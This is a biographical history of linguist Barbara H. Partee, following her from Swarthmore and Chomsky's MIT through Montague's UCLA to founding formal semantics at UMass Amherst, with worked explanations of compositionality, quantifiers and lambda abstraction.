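# Barbara H. Partee: from Chomsky's MIT to the founding of formal semantics at UMass Amherst

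## Mathematics, Russian and Chomsky's first PhD class, 1957–1965

Barbara H. Partee (born 1940) is an American linguist and one of the founders of formal semantics, the study of linguistic meaning with tools from logic. She trained as a syntactician under Noam Chomsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), learned a logic-based theory of meaning from the philosopher Richard Montague at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst from 1972. In the early 1960s, linguists could describe the structure of an English sentence in great detail but had very little to say about its meaning. Logicians had precise theories of meaning, but for artificial languages. The Franklin Institute's *Barbara H. Partee*, a profile for her Benjamin Franklin Medal, credits her with bringing Chomsky's and Montague's approaches together.

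Syntax is the study of how words combine into sentences. English allows "The dog bit the man", for example, but not "Dog the man the bit". Semantics is the study of what words and sentences mean, for instance that "bachelor" applies only to unmarried men. Formal semanticists focus on truth conditions, which are what the world would have to be like for a sentence to be true. Someone who understands "Mary has visited Moscow" may not know whether it is true, but does know that it is true if Mary has been there at least once. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a phrase or sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. "The man bit the dog" and "The dog bit the man" differ in meaning because they combine the same words differently.

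### Swarthmore and the Penn seminar

Partee started at Swarthmore College in 1957, torn between mathematics and Russian. In an autobiographical note for the LINGUIST List, an online network for linguists, she recalled that she loved the grammar in Russian, but nobody could major in grammar. The language majors saw it as something to get through before literature, and literature classes scared her because she could not tell right answers from wrong ones. So she majored in mathematics and hoped to minor in Russian and philosophy.

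Swarthmore's honours programme required the minors to be related to the major. In the spring of 1959 the head of the mathematics department, a Mr Brinkmann, offered to help Partee invent a connection. He had heard of a new field called "mathematical linguistics" or "machine translation". Computers use logic, and logic was one of the philosophy seminars she wanted. Sputnik had gone up less than two years before, so people would want machines to translate Russian. She wrote this up and the college approved it. She later described formal semantics, which did not exist in 1959, as "what I had unwittingly been preparing for".

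Once Partee knew the word "linguistics", she began to notice it, and in the summer of 1960 she attended a seminar on structural linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania for people with a background in mathematics, philosophy or psychology. Henry Hiż taught it, with guest lectures by Zellig Harris and Hans Herzberger. The students learned the foundations of Harris's version of transformational grammar, partly by filling in charts of which expressions can occur together. David Lewis and Gilbert Harman, who both later became prominent philosophers, were also new to linguistics. Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor, who had just finished doctorates in philosophy at Princeton, sat at the back and heckled. They later wrote the first semantic theory for Chomsky's grammar, and Lewis wrote the best-known attack on that theory.

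People at Penn knew that a former student of Harris's named Chomsky was about to start a graduate programme at MIT. That autumn Partee went to Cambridge to meet him and repeated Brinkmann's story that she was a mathematics major who liked languages, and that she understood he did mathematical linguistics or machine translation or something of the kind. She was later embarrassed by this introduction, but remembered his answer as gentle. Chomsky told her that he was interested in mathematical linguistics, which he saw as a branch of psychology. He considered machine translation a separate subject and was somewhat sceptical about it, but said MIT would offer courses in both, so she could find out which she preferred.

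### Training at MIT and MITRE

The programme was too new to have a reputation. According to MIT News' *50 years of linguistics*, Jerome Wiesner, who directed MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, and William Locke, head of the Department of Modern Languages, proposed it in the autumn of 1960, with Chomsky and the phonologist Morris Halle on the faculty. MIT made no effort to recruit, but six students, including Partee, arrived in September 1961, and at least seven more came the following year. Arnold Zwicky, who took his doctorate in the same year as Partee, names Chomsky, Halle, Edward Klima and Paul Postal as his teachers in his memoir of Fodor, *Jerry Fodor* (2017), and adds two seminars with Katz and Fodor, who had by then moved to MIT.

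The training centered on transformational grammar. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky had proposed that one set of rules builds simple "kernel" sentences and that further rules, called transformations, turn one structure into another. A negation transformation, for instance, turns "The airplanes will fly" into "The airplanes will not fly". One attraction of the theory was its account of hidden ambiguities. "The shooting of the hunters" has a single structure on the surface, but a transformational grammar can derive it from either "The hunters shoot" or "They shoot the hunters". Partee (2011) singles out this argument of Chomsky's in *Formal Semantics*, her history of the field. By 1965 Chomsky had reworked the starting point of such derivations into deep structure, the structure of a sentence before transformations apply. The passive sentence "The hunters were seen by Mary", for example,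 has a deep structure in which Mary is the subject.

In *Language and Logic*, a lecture given sixty years later, Partee (2020) called these years "Heaven" and said she had become a "Chomsky disciple". She also absorbed the programme's view of which work mattered, with some discomfort. Her 2005 essay "Reflections of a Formal Semanticist", excerpted by the blog left-over-junk (2008) in *Barbara Partee の回想*, describes a department that valued theoretical argument above everything else and considered some problems "Interesting with a capital I". Partee was in the field because she found it fun, but she learned not to say so too publicly and to choose problems for which she could claim some larger theoretical importance. By 2005 she had made this habit her own and applied it when she refereed papers and advised students.

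Despite Chomsky's scepticism, Partee took Victor Yngve's course in machine translation. She spent the summers of 1963, 1964 and 1965 at the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, in a group of graduate students under Donald Walker. Her emails in Science and Revolution's *Chomsky's students recall their time at the MITRE Corporation* give the fullest account of the work. In the first summer, the students could choose any topic related to getting computers to process English and answer questions. Partee chose tenses and adverbs, which led to her first talk to the Linguistic Society of America, on the syntax of plain and counterfactual conditionals ("if it rains" as against "if it had rained").

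Walker then decided that the Air Force would need to see more collective work. In 1964 the group wrote a grammar for a fragment of English, the "MITRE Grammar", and over the winter two programmers, Joyce Friedman and Ted Haines, worked on turning it into a program. They found bugs and places where the linguists had not said what should happen. The students spent the summer of 1965 on repairs. Chomsky came out to advise them, and the group coined the term "Chomsky-adjunction", which is still in use, for his proposal on how a transformation should attach one piece of a sentence's structure to another. Memories differ on how much he took part. Zwicky recalled several visits to look at the grammar, while another student, Bruce Fraser, recalled that Chomsky did not talk with them much about their work.

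Walker argued to the Air Force that in a nuclear war the generals would be underground with their computers, and that teaching the computers English would be easier than teaching the generals to program. Partee, asked to present the work to visiting officers, told them that a real grammar of English would probably take 100 linguists 100 years, and Walker had to talk fast to recover. She was not sure anybody believed the story about the generals, and thought the students saw the arrangement as "something like benign pacifist sabotage". The compiler of the emails suspects that the former students play down the Air Force's interest in command and control. But the accounts agree that the linguistic work was ordinary syntactic research, with the unusual requirement that a machine be able to follow every rule.

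### The dissertation

Partee wrote her dissertation, *Subject and object in modern English* (1965), under the name Barbara Hall, in the Department of Modern Languages with Chomsky as her adviser. It is short (the bibliography starts on page 93 of the 1979 Garland edition) and is about what the grammatical relations "subject of" and "object of" amount to once a sentence has both an underlying and a derived structure. The Franklin Institute describes it more broadly, as an attempt to synthesise all earlier work on English syntax in Chomsky's framework, which fits her original plan better than the thesis she submitted. By the Institute's own account, she reached that goal only later, at UCLA, with two colleagues and a team of ten doctoral students.

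In the passive example above, "Mary" is the underlying subject and "the hunters" is the derived subject, the phrase in subject position after the transformations have applied. According to the publisher's abstract of *Subject and Object in Modern English*, Partee first compared two possible definitions of "derived subject". She then asked whether some derived subjects were also underlying subjects, as grammarians had assumed. The rest of the work concerns relations inside the verb phrase: direct and indirect objects, phrases of place and direction, and phrases beginning with "with" and "of".

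That last item looks odd until one sees the sentences that raise the problem. In his lecture notes Gawron (2007), in *Aspect, Roles, and Lexical Semantics*, collects pairs of the following kind and notes that Partee's thesis studied many of them:

- Bees swarmed in the garden. / The garden was swarming with bees.
- John loaded hay onto the wagon. / John loaded the wagon with hay.
- John drained the blood from the skull. / John drained the skull of blood.

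Each pair describes much the same event with the same verb, but a different participant is the subject or the object. A transformational grammarian has to decide whether the two sentences share a deep structure. If they do, and the bees are the underlying subject in both, then "the garden" is a subject only on the surface, although the sentence doesn't look like a passive. If they don't, the grammar needs some other way to record that the bees do the swarming in both sentences. Partee treated this as a question of syntax, but it is hard to state without mentioning who is doing what to whom. Later linguists took up the same pairs in theories of how a verb's meaning determines its subject and object.

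The Franklin Institute also calls her the first woman to earn a PhD in linguistics at MIT, and the department's records support this. The list of graduates in MIT Linguistics' *1965 to present* begins with thirteen graduates from 1965, and "Barbara Hall (Partee)" is the only woman among them. The next woman on the list, Nancy Woo, graduated in 1969.

### Meaning without truth conditions

Partee suggests several reasons why American linguists had long neglected meaning. Fieldworkers began with sounds and word forms, and seldom got beyond a little syntax and a dictionary. Behaviourists held that meaning could not be studied scientifically because it was unobservable. In 1957 Chomsky argued that semantic notions were no use in constructing a grammar, but he also held that a good grammar should provide a basis for describing meaning.

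Chomsky had also noticed that a transformation could change what a sentence meant. His example used quantifiers, expressions of quantity such as "everyone" or "two languages". Suppose one person in a room knows only French and German, and another only Spanish and Italian. "Everyone in this room knows at least two languages" can then be true. The passive version, "At least two languages are known by everyone in this room", is false, at least on what Chomsky took to be its normal reading, because there are no two languages that everyone knows. Linguists later argued over these judgements. Some thought the passive sentence was ambiguous, and others thought both sentences were.

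Katz and Fodor were the first to try to add a semantic component to Chomsky's grammar, in papers of the early 1960s. They began from compositionality, a word their 1963 paper may have been the first to use. They reasoned that since there are infinitely many sentences and speakers can understand ones they have never heard, speakers must work out each new meaning from the sentence's parts and the grammar. Their procedure followed the syntax step by step. To interpret "The airplanes will not fly", one kind of rule computed a meaning for the kernel sentence "The airplanes will fly". A second kind, tied to the negation transformation, then converted it into the meaning of the negative sentence. Partee sees this as similar in aim to Montague's later method.

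The weakness of Katz and Fodor's theory was that it treated a meaning as a bundle of semantic features, so that "bachelor" might be analysed as human, male, adult and unmarried. Merging bundles works well enough for "old bachelor", but it would give "Mary admires John" and "John admires Mary" the same features. Katz and Fodor later added some structure to deal with verbs that have two arguments, but Partee calls the result still very primitive. They did not deal with quantifiers at all, understandably, because "every bachelor" does not pick out a bachelor who has one more feature than the others. The theory could account for ambiguity (several readings), anomaly (no reading) and synonymy (a shared reading), but not for what the world must be like for a reading to be true.

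Lewis, Partee's fellow student from the Penn seminar, made this his main criticism in 1970. He called the language of features "Markerese" and pointed out that one can know the Markerese translation of an English sentence without knowing the conditions under which the sentence would be true. A person with a Finnish–Hungarian dictionary and no knowledge of either language is in a similar position. "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics", Lewis wrote. Linguists had a partial answer, since they took Markerese to be innate and universal, so that speakers already understood it and needed no further translation. They aimed to describe what is in a speaker's head, and could not see what truth had to do with that. Partee thinks they were right that linguists need not be concerned with whether a sentence is actually true, but had not grasped that a speaker's knowledge includes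 the sentence's truth conditions.

Meanwhile Katz and Postal had made a proposal in 1964 that did not depend on Markerese at all. In the older grammar "Mary has not visited Moscow" came from the affirmative sentence by an optional transformation, which added the negation and so changed the meaning. Katz and Postal put an abstract element, Neg, into the deep structure instead, and argued that there were syntactic reasons for doing so anyway:

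[Neg [Mary [has [visited Moscow]]]] → [Mary [has not [visited Moscow]]]

The negative meaning is now present from the beginning, and the transformation only puts "not" in its place. They treated questions the same way, with an element Q that leads to "Has Mary visited Moscow?". If every transformation works like this, transformations preserve meaning, and semantic rules need to apply only to deep structure, while pronunciation rules apply to surface structure.

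Even people with no worked-out theory of meaning could test the claim by finding pairs of sentences related by a transformation and asking whether they meant the same thing. As Gawron notes, "The garden was swarming with bees" suggests bees all over the garden, while "Bees swarmed in the garden" does not. A transformation that derived one from the other would therefore not quite preserve meaning. Chomsky nonetheless tentatively adopted the hypothesis in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), and by Partee's account most generative grammarians believed it when she left for UCLA that year. The hypothesis broke down within a few years because of quantifiers, which were among the problems that had already interested her as a student.

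## Los Angeles, 1965–1972: joining Montague's semantics to Chomsky's syntax

Partee's first job was at UCLA, where Robert Stockwell was about to found a linguistics department. From April 1966 she, Stockwell and Paul Schachter led a group of graduate students who tried to combine everything that transformational grammarians had found out about English into a single grammar. The Air Force again paid for the work, because Bruce Fraser, one of the students from the MITRE summers, was now a lieutenant in the Air Force Systems Command and persuaded his office to fund the project.

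Stockwell, Schachter and Partee (1968) reported the results in two volumes, *Integration of Transformational Theories on English Syntax*. They had promised a fully integrated set of rules in the framework of Chomsky's *Aspects*. By August 1969, when they signed the preface, they were calling the transformational analysis of English "a many-tentacled monster". Nearly a third of the work they surveyed had appeared after the project began, and some areas of English syntax had no literature at all. They admitted that their rules did not all fit together. Joyce Friedman, who had helped program the MITRE grammar, had built a system that could have tested the rules for consistency, but the group wrote too many of the rules too late to test them all and ran only two small test grammars on the system.

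Partee was responsible for the chapters on determiners (words like "the" and "every"), pronouns and negation. Throughout, the group tried to keep to the Katz–Postal hypothesis that transformations preserve meaning. This affected how they treated nouns like "proposal", which earlier grammarians had derived from sentences containing the verb. "The president proposed to end the war" means that he would end it himself, but "the president's proposal to end the war" leaves open who would do it. "The tradition continued" would also have to be the source of both "the continuation of the tradition" and "the continuity of the tradition", which mean different things. Stockwell and colleagues therefore followed a recent suggestion of Chomsky's and listed such nouns in the dictionary. An abridged version of the report came out in 1973 as *The Major Syntactic Structures of English*. By then, few people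 still thought the hypothesis could be saved in its original form.

### The trouble with quantifiers

In Partee's telling, what went wrong was that "linguists discovered quantifiers!" A transformation called Equi-NP Deletion removes a noun phrase that repeats an earlier one:

- John wants John to win. → John wants to win.
- Everyone wants everyone to win. → Everyone wants to win.

The meaning stays the same in the first pair but changes in the second. If every runner in a race hopes to beat all the others, then everyone wants to win, but nobody wants everyone to win. Other transformations also changed meaning. One turned "Every candidate voted for every candidate" into "Every candidate voted for himself". Another turned "Every number is even or every number is odd", which is false, into "Every number is even or odd", which is true.

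Linguists responded in two ways. The generative semanticists, among them George Lakoff, James McCawley and Paul Postal, kept the principle that deep structure determines meaning and made deep structure more abstract, until it looked much like a formula of logic. The interpretive semanticists, Chomsky and Ray Jackendoff, wanted syntactic evidence for any syntactic structure. "Every student answered one question correctly" can mean that all the students got the same question right, or that each got some question right, possibly a different one. Nothing in the syntax suggests two deep structures, so the interpretivists gave the sentence one and derived both readings with rules that applied at the surface. Partee thought the generative semanticists took meaning more seriously, but some linguists found their syntax implausible. The interpretivists had many insights, but their semantics often looked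 improvised.

Partee's 1971 paper, "On the Requirement that Transformations Preserve Meaning", set out the main problems on each side and came to no definite conclusion, which she considered a shortcoming at the time. She had already come across Montague's theory when she wrote the paper but did not understand it well enough to say anything about it. She later thought writing the paper had prepared her to see what the theory was good for.

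### Montague turns to English

Richard Montague had studied under Alfred Tarski, the logician who showed how to define truth for a formal language, and had taught philosophy at UCLA since 1955. For most of his career he had no interest in analysing English. In a 1964 logic textbook, he and Donald Kalish wrote that a systematic study of the logic of ordinary English would be "either extremely laborious or impossible", and that they would not find it rewarding anyway.

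In *Richard Montague's Turn Towards Natural Language*, Caponigro (2026) traces the change of mind to a seminar Montague taught in Amsterdam in early 1966, at first with the philosopher and linguist Frits Staal. Its two main texts were W.V.O. Quine's *Word and Object* and Chomsky's *Aspects*. Montague had started *Aspects* the previous autumn and recommended it warmly to his student Hans Kamp, then told him two or three weeks later that it was a complete waste of time. He admired the opening chapter on method but thought nothing of substance followed. He also objected to a theory of meaning that left out truth and entailment.

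The date is well supported. In a grant application of early 1968, Montague wrote that he had first had his ideas about grammar in the spring of 1966. In August 1967 he told a symposium that he and Kamp had worked out a formal treatment of part of English, and by March 1968 he was presenting a detailed version to his students. His motives are less certain. Caponigro plausibly infers that Montague read Quine and Chomsky and felt he could do better. In *Montague's "Linguistic" Work*, Partee reports finding notes in the UCLA archives for a July 1968 talk in which Montague blamed "2 annoyances": philosophers who separated formal from informal languages, and the noise coming from MIT. He added that analysing ordinary language was "both rather easy and not very important", which Partee found a rude shock. She had no part in his turn to the subject, since the two had not yet met in January 1966,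 according to Caponigro's 2021 draft biography.

### How the method works

Montague set out his theory in three papers: "English as a Formal Language", "Universal Grammar" and "The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English", which semanticists call PTQ. A simplified version of the method in PTQ follows.

A model is a mathematical stand-in for a way the world might be. It contains a set of individuals and specifies what the basic words apply to. Suppose a model contains three people, Ann, Bea and Cal, and only Ann and Bea smile. "Ann smiles" is then true in the model and "Everyone smiles" is false. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every model in which the first is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* treats this definition as basic to the theory. The model above therefore shows that "Ann smiles" does not entail "Everyone smiles".

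Each expression also has a semantic type, the kind of thing it denotes. A sentence denotes a truth value, true or false. The verb "smiles" denotes a property, which one can think of as a function that returns "true" for an individual who smiles and "false" otherwise. The idea of combining meanings by applying a function to something goes back to Gottlob Frege in the nineteenth century.

Quantifiers seem to be a problem for this, because "everyone" doesn't name an individual. Logicians translated "Ann smiles" as smile(ann) and "Everyone smiles" as ∀x[smile(x)], "for every person x, x smiles". The formulas differ in structure even though the English sentences don't, and many logicians took this mismatch as a sign that English was illogical. They also translated by intuition, without rules for getting from the English sentence to the formula. Montague removed the mismatch by giving all noun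 phrases the same type. "Everyone" denotes the set of properties that every person has, and "Ann" denotes the set of properties that Ann has. Each sentence is then true if the set denoted by its subject contains the property of smiling.

To write this down, Montague used lambda abstraction, a notation invented by the logician Alonzo Church. The expression "x wins" is an open statement, neither true nor false until someone settles who x is. Putting λx in front turns it into the property of winning, λx[win(x)]. Applying the property to Ann puts her in place of x and gives win(ann). One can abstract over properties in the same way, with P standing for any property:

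- Ann: λP[P(ann)]
- everyone: λP[∀x P(x)]

Applying the second of these to the property of smiling gives ∀x[smile(x)], the logicians' formula, but now a rule has produced it.

Finally, every syntactic rule has a corresponding semantic rule. For example, one syntactic rule joins a noun phrase and a verb phrase into a sentence, and its semantic counterpart applies the meaning of the noun phrase to the meaning of the verb phrase. Building a sentence therefore also builds its meaning, and compositionality holds throughout.

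Montague's grammar gave a new account of the ambiguity in "Every student answered one question correctly". One can first form "every student answered it correctly", with "it" as a variable, and then bring in "one question". This gives the reading on which every student answered the same question correctly. Bringing in "every student" last gives the reading on which the questions may differ. The ambiguity comes from the order in which the sentence is built. Neither side in the linguists' dispute had considered this option, because both were looking for a level of structure to interpret, whereas Montague interpreted the steps of construction.

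### Partee and Montague, 1968–1971

Partee dates her first contact with Montague to the autumn of 1968, when she first sat in on his seminar on "English as a Formal Language" (Partee 2020 and elsewhere), though some short biographies place it in the 1970s. David Lewis, whom she knew from the Penn seminar of 1960, was by then teaching philosophy at UCLA and introduced them. She attended with Lewis and her student Frank Heny, and asked Lewis what she called very naïve questions, including "what are these lambdas?", which he always answered patiently. In her note for the LINGUIST List, she wrote that she discovered at UCLA that "semantics could be serious too".

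Linguists and philosophers were only beginning to talk to each other. In August 1969 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Gilbert Harman invited a dozen of them to Stanford. Partee found the meeting stimulating but did not think it changed anyone's mind about anything important, and Quine called it a fiasco at bridge-building. Partee thought it was a pity that Montague was not invited.

The following May she helped to put that right by organising a two-day conference at UCLA with the philosopher Martin Tweedale and the linguist Talmy Givón. They had to hold it in a church basement because Governor Reagan had closed the university after protests over the bombing of Cambodia. Partee spoke on whether De Morgan's law, a rule of logic about negation, operates in English. She considers the talk forgettable, as she could not find an analysis of "neither ... nor" that satisfied her both as syntax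 and as semantics.

While presenting "Universal Grammar", Montague mentioned a simple rule that combines an adjective with a noun. Lakoff interrupted to ask whether Montague didn't know that adjectives came from relative clauses ("the red house" from "the house which is red"). Montague asked why anyone would think that. Partee jumped up and explained each man's reasoning to the other. During the coffee break Montague told her that she was the "only linguist who it is not the case that I can't talk to", which was the closest he ever came to complimenting her.

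That autumn Montague presented PTQ at a workshop at Stanford. The participants gave their papers in September and met again in November to comment on one another's. Partee put all her effort into commenting on Montague's paper, comparing his syntax with transformational grammar. The philosopher David Kaplan said that by listening "inversely" he had learned something about how transformational grammars worked. Montague did not object to her description of his work, which reassured her.

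PTQ also contains a puzzle that Montague credits to "Professor Partee": "the temperature is ninety but it is rising". If the temperature is the number ninety, it seems to follow that ninety is rising. Montague's solution was to distinguish the temperature's value at a given moment from the function that gives its value at every moment. Ninety is only the current value, while "rising" describes how the function behaves over time, so it doesn't follow that ninety is rising.

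Montague died violently on 7 March 1971, aged 40, a few days after he finished editing PTQ. Partee had been planning a grant proposal on problems of meaning that she hoped would interest him. She has suggested that his absence may be one reason the field became so cooperative, since the people who took up his theory had to develop it without him.

### "Everyone was eager to win"

Partee found a way to join the two theories that summer, at a six-week institute at the University of California, Irvine. Davidson and Harman had brought together about a hundred people there, mostly young philosophy professors. Partee was the linguist among the lecturers for the first three weeks, and she commuted to the second half to hear Quine, Kaplan, Saul Kripke and others.

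The obstacle was Equi-NP Deletion, which derived "Mary was eager to win" from "Mary was eager for Mary to win". Montague's rules build the meaning of a whole from the complete meanings of its parts, so once the meaning of "Mary to win" is included, no semantic operation corresponds to deleting "Mary". This problem is easy to overlook with a name, but not with a quantifier, because "Everyone was eager to win" does not mean "Everyone was eager for everyone to win".

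Suppose that Ann, Bea and Cal are the only contestants in a race, and that each is eager for her own victory and nobody else's. "Everyone was eager to win" is true. On the deletion analysis it comes from "everyone was eager for everyone to win", which means:

∀x[x was eager for [∀y[y wins]]]

To check this, take Ann. The formula requires her to be eager for Ann, Bea and Cal all to win. She isn't, so the formula is false, and Bea and Cal fail in the same way. What the English sentence means is:

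∀x[x was eager for [x wins]]

When x is Ann, the formula requires Ann to be eager for Ann to win, and she is. Bea is eager for Bea to win and Cal for Cal to win, so the formula is true. The understood subject of "win" must therefore be a variable that takes a different value for each contestant, and "everyone" must not occur in the embedded clause.

Following Montague, Partee solved this by letting "to win" denote the property λx[win(x)]. "Eager" then combines with a property, and being eager to win is being eager to have that property oneself. "Everyone" enters only once, as the subject of the whole sentence. A similar analysis solves the other quantifier problems. "Every candidate voted for himself" attributes to every candidate the property λx[x voted for x], and "Every number is even or odd" attributes to every number the property λx[x is even or x is odd].

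Montague's rules could have handled "to win" without a transformation, but Partee needed transformations for phrases like "to see herself". She proposed deriving the verb phrase from the open sentence "she₀ sees her₀self", in which the shared index marks the same variable, and using lambda abstraction to supply its meaning. This kept much of the machinery of Chomsky's syntax but required the rules to apply to open sentences. In her view, transformations had broken down because linguists had applied them only to complete sentences, such as the old kernel sentences. Logicians had been building quantified formulas from open formulas since Frege.

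Chomskyan syntacticians eventually made a corresponding change, replacing the deleted noun phrase with a silent element, PRO, which they interpreted as a bound variable. Partee says the linguist Tanya Reinhart probably influenced this change.

### Bringing Montague to linguists

Partee published the solution in papers of 1973 and 1975, the later one titled "Montague Grammar and Transformational Grammar". Richmond Thomason, a philosopher who had also been at Irvine, edited Montague's papers as *Formal Philosophy* (1974) and wrote a long introduction. Partee says that her papers and Thomason's edition first introduced Montague's work to linguists. She and Thomason made much the same argument, that with a strong enough semantics, the syntax could stay close to the visible sentence and still deal with the problems of meaning that had driven the generative semanticists to their abstract structures.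 Montague's own papers were hard to read, and Zimmermann, in *On PTQ*, thinks the theory reached a wider audience of linguists chiefly through Partee's 1975 paper.

Others had brought the two traditions together before Partee. Lewis's "General Semantics" (1970) combined a Chomskyan syntax, including transformations, with a truth-conditional semantics. Terence Parsons had circulated "A Semantics for English" in 1968. Max Cresswell, who attended Montague's lectures in early 1970, went home to New Zealand and wrote a book on the formal analysis of language. Edward Keenan organised the first international conference on formal semantics in Cambridge in 1973. Partee's contribution was to identify an operation on which the two theories clashed and show how to resolve the conflict. This required detailed knowledge of transformations, which few of the philosophers had.

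Combining the theories as they stood soon became less urgent. Once the semantics could do so much, linguists such as David Dowty and Gerald Gazdar began to question the need for some transformations, or perhaps all of them.

### Chomsky's scepticism

In 1954 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel invited linguists and logicians to work together on syntax and semantics. Chomsky replied in 1955 that the logicians' artificial languages were too unlike natural languages for their methods to help. He did not change his mind when Montague's work appeared. Partee, citing a 1975 paper of his, describes him as deeply sceptical of formal semantics and of compositionality in any form. She has never found an explanation for his attitude that satisfies her, but she suggests two possible reasons.

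One is that he saw formal semantics as an attack on the autonomy of syntax, the principle that linguists should state syntactic rules in syntactic terms, without appeal to meaning. Partee replies that syntax in Montague grammar is descriptively autonomous, since the rules that put words together do not mention meanings. It isn't autonomous in explaining why a language has the syntax it has, and she sees no rational basis for thinking that it should be. The disagreement is real. In *Aspects* Chomsky had written that there was no way, at present, to show that considerations of meaning play a role in the choice of a syntactic analysis. That is hard to reconcile with Partee's argument about "Everyone was eager to win", in which she rejects a syntactic analysis because of its truth conditions.

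The other possible reason is that Chomsky wanted to describe what speakers have in their heads, while Frege and Montague kept the study of meaning separate from the study of anyone's knowledge of it. Partee grants that there are deep puzzles here, such as how a finite brain could grasp the meaning of a sentence if that meaning depends on models full of possible worlds. She doesn't think anyone has solved them, but she also doesn't think they prevent progress in analysing particular constructions.

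She responds the same way to a related objection, which Postal considered fatal. If meanings are truth conditions, all mathematical truths have the same meaning, since none of them could have been false. Anyone who believes that two and two are four should then believe every theorem. Partee regards this as a difficult problem and says she tried several times to solve it "without notable success". But she knows of no rival theory that has a good solution either, and sees no reason to give up the analysis of quantifiers because of a problem about belief. The right theory of attitudes like eagerness will have to distinguish Ann's wish to win from a wish that everyone should win.

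## Amherst from 1972: the department, her students and her standing in the profession

While Partee was teaching her first seminars on Montague grammar at UCLA in early 1972, Robert Stockwell asked her when she was going to "get back to doing linguistics". That autumn she moved to Amherst, where the linguistics department was less than a year old. UMass Amherst's *History of the Department* dates the trustees' approval to December 1971. Donald Freeman, the first head, wanted a first-rate graduate programme, and by 1972 he had eight faculty members in a handful of rooms. The department offered only graduate degrees until 1998, according to UMass Amherst's *Linguistics Department Celebrates 50 Years* (2023).

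Partee came as a syntactician, but she also taught introductory semantics and Montague grammar. Terence Parsons joined the philosophy department at the same time, and in 1973 he and Partee won a joint grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Emmon Bach joined them that year. According to Zwicky's *Emmon Bach* (2014), he had a doctorate in Germanic studies and had taught German and then linguistics at the University of Texas. He too became a Montague grammarian. Partee's chronology of the field, *The Beginnings of Formal Semantics*, describes how the three taught jointly in various combinations and supervised the first semantics PhDs together. Parsons left around 1979. Angelika Kratzer, a semanticist from the University of Konstanz in Germany, came in the mid-1980s.

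In the summer of 1974 the department hosted the Linguistic Institute, the summer school of the Linguistic Society of America (LSA). About 80 people took Partee's course on Montague grammar. She also ran a six-week seminar on sentences like "John seeks a unicorn", which can be true even though there are no unicorns. David Lewis, Richmond Thomason, Hans Kamp and Edward Keenan took part, and one subgroup, on fictional entities and similar problems, called itself "Entia non grata". Partee thought the Institute mattered as much for the acquaintances people made as for what they learned. She had overlapped with Kamp at UCLA, for example, but only got to know him well that summer.

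Her collection *Montague Grammar* followed in 1976. Most of the contributors extended Montague's small fragment of English to cover plurals, questions, comparatives, relative clauses and other constructions. Muffy Siegel, one of Partee's students, wrote on adjectives in English and Russian. "Olga is a beautiful dancer" can mean that Olga is beautiful and dances, or that she dances beautifully. Russian has separate short and long forms for many adjectives, and Siegel used the difference to argue that adjectives belong to two categories with different types of meaning.

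Linguistics students also needed the mathematics, and most of them, unlike Partee, had not majored in it. *Mathematical Methods in Linguistics* (1990), which she wrote with Alice ter Meulen and Robert Wall, starts with sets and functions and proceeds through logic and algebra to lambda abstraction, quantifiers and the theory of formal grammars.

### Learning semantics at Amherst

Irene Heim, a student in Munich, wrote in 1976 to six American universities that seemed to have good formal semantics. Five sent brochures at most, but Partee wrote her a real letter. Heim came in 1977, planning to stay a year, and stayed for the PhD. Partee's *Irene Heim in the History of Formal Semantics* (2015), a talk based partly on interviews with Heim, includes her recollection that the class in the Montague grammar course was always thinking about how to extend the theory and do better, which was new to her.

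Gennaro Chierchia's years at Amherst, 1979 to 1983, are the best documented, because Partee wrote a memoir of them, *Portrait of a semanticist as a young man*. He applied from Rome with a background entirely in philosophy. The department had no writing sample and had never heard of his referees, so the application looked "risky". But a Fulbright fellowship would pay for his first year, and the department admitted him without promising a second.

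He skipped the introductory course and went straight into Montague Grammar, where he got the only A+ for a term paper on Greg Carlson's dissertation. Carlson, another Amherst student, had finished it two years earlier. In the spring he took a seminar that Partee taught with a computer scientist, Elliot Soloway, and a visitor who had worked with Joyce Friedman on computer models of Montague grammar. His term paper for the seminar was about belief sentences, the problem that Postal had considered fatal to truth-conditional semantics.

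Students also had to write two long papers before the dissertation, one of them in phonology or historical linguistics. Chierchia would happily have avoided phonology, but he found he enjoyed it and published his paper on a pattern of consonant doubling in Italian.

Faculty and students presented unfinished work in the advanced seminars. In the autumn of 1980 Partee and the syntactician Edwin Williams continued their argument about formal semantics and Chomsky's "logical form" in a seminar on anaphora, the way pronouns and similar expressions get their meaning from earlier ones. Partee and Bach presented new work on reflexives, and Heim, still a student, presented the problem she was trying to solve in her dissertation.

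Grants from the Sloan Foundation paid for visitors from neighbouring fields. One was Ray Turner, a theoretical computer scientist, who lectured on Monday evenings in 1981. After the first lecture, a couple of the linguistics students told Partee that they hadn't understood a word. Turner had what she calls a constitutional aversion to giving examples, so she spent the week working some out, checked them with him, and gave the lecture again the next Monday. They carried on like this for about half the semester, and she often needed two or three hours to retell what he had covered in one.

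Partee acknowledged that the technical parts of a paper her student Chierchia published in 1982 were over her head, and she relied on colleagues in philosophy to judge them. She supervised much of his dissertation by post from the Netherlands, where she and Bach spent 1982–83. He sent chapters and she sent back pages of comments and questions.

### What the dissertations solved

Robin Cooper (1975), Siegel (1976) and Carlson (1977) were Partee's first PhDs at Amherst, and all three had Bach and Parsons on their committees. Cooper worked on ambiguities like the one in "Every student answered one question correctly". Montague gave the sentence two syntactic derivations, one for each reading, but Cooper needed only one. When his semantic rules reach "one question", they can store its meaning, leave a variable in its place and bring the meaning back later. If it comes back after "every student"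 has applied, the sentence means that all the students got the same question right. This gives both readings without treating the sentence as syntactically ambiguous, and the interpretive semanticists had seen no evidence for such an ambiguity.

Carlson's problem was the "bare plural", a plural noun with no article or quantifier. "Dogs bark" is about dogs in general, but "Dogs are barking outside" is only about some dogs. Carlson argued that "dogs" always names a kind of animal, so the word is not ambiguous. The difference comes from the rest of the sentence, since a kind is barking outside if some of its members are. This also explains "Dogs are widespread", because "widespread" can't describe an individual dog. Carlson's *Curriculum Vitae* names Partee as his dissertation director.

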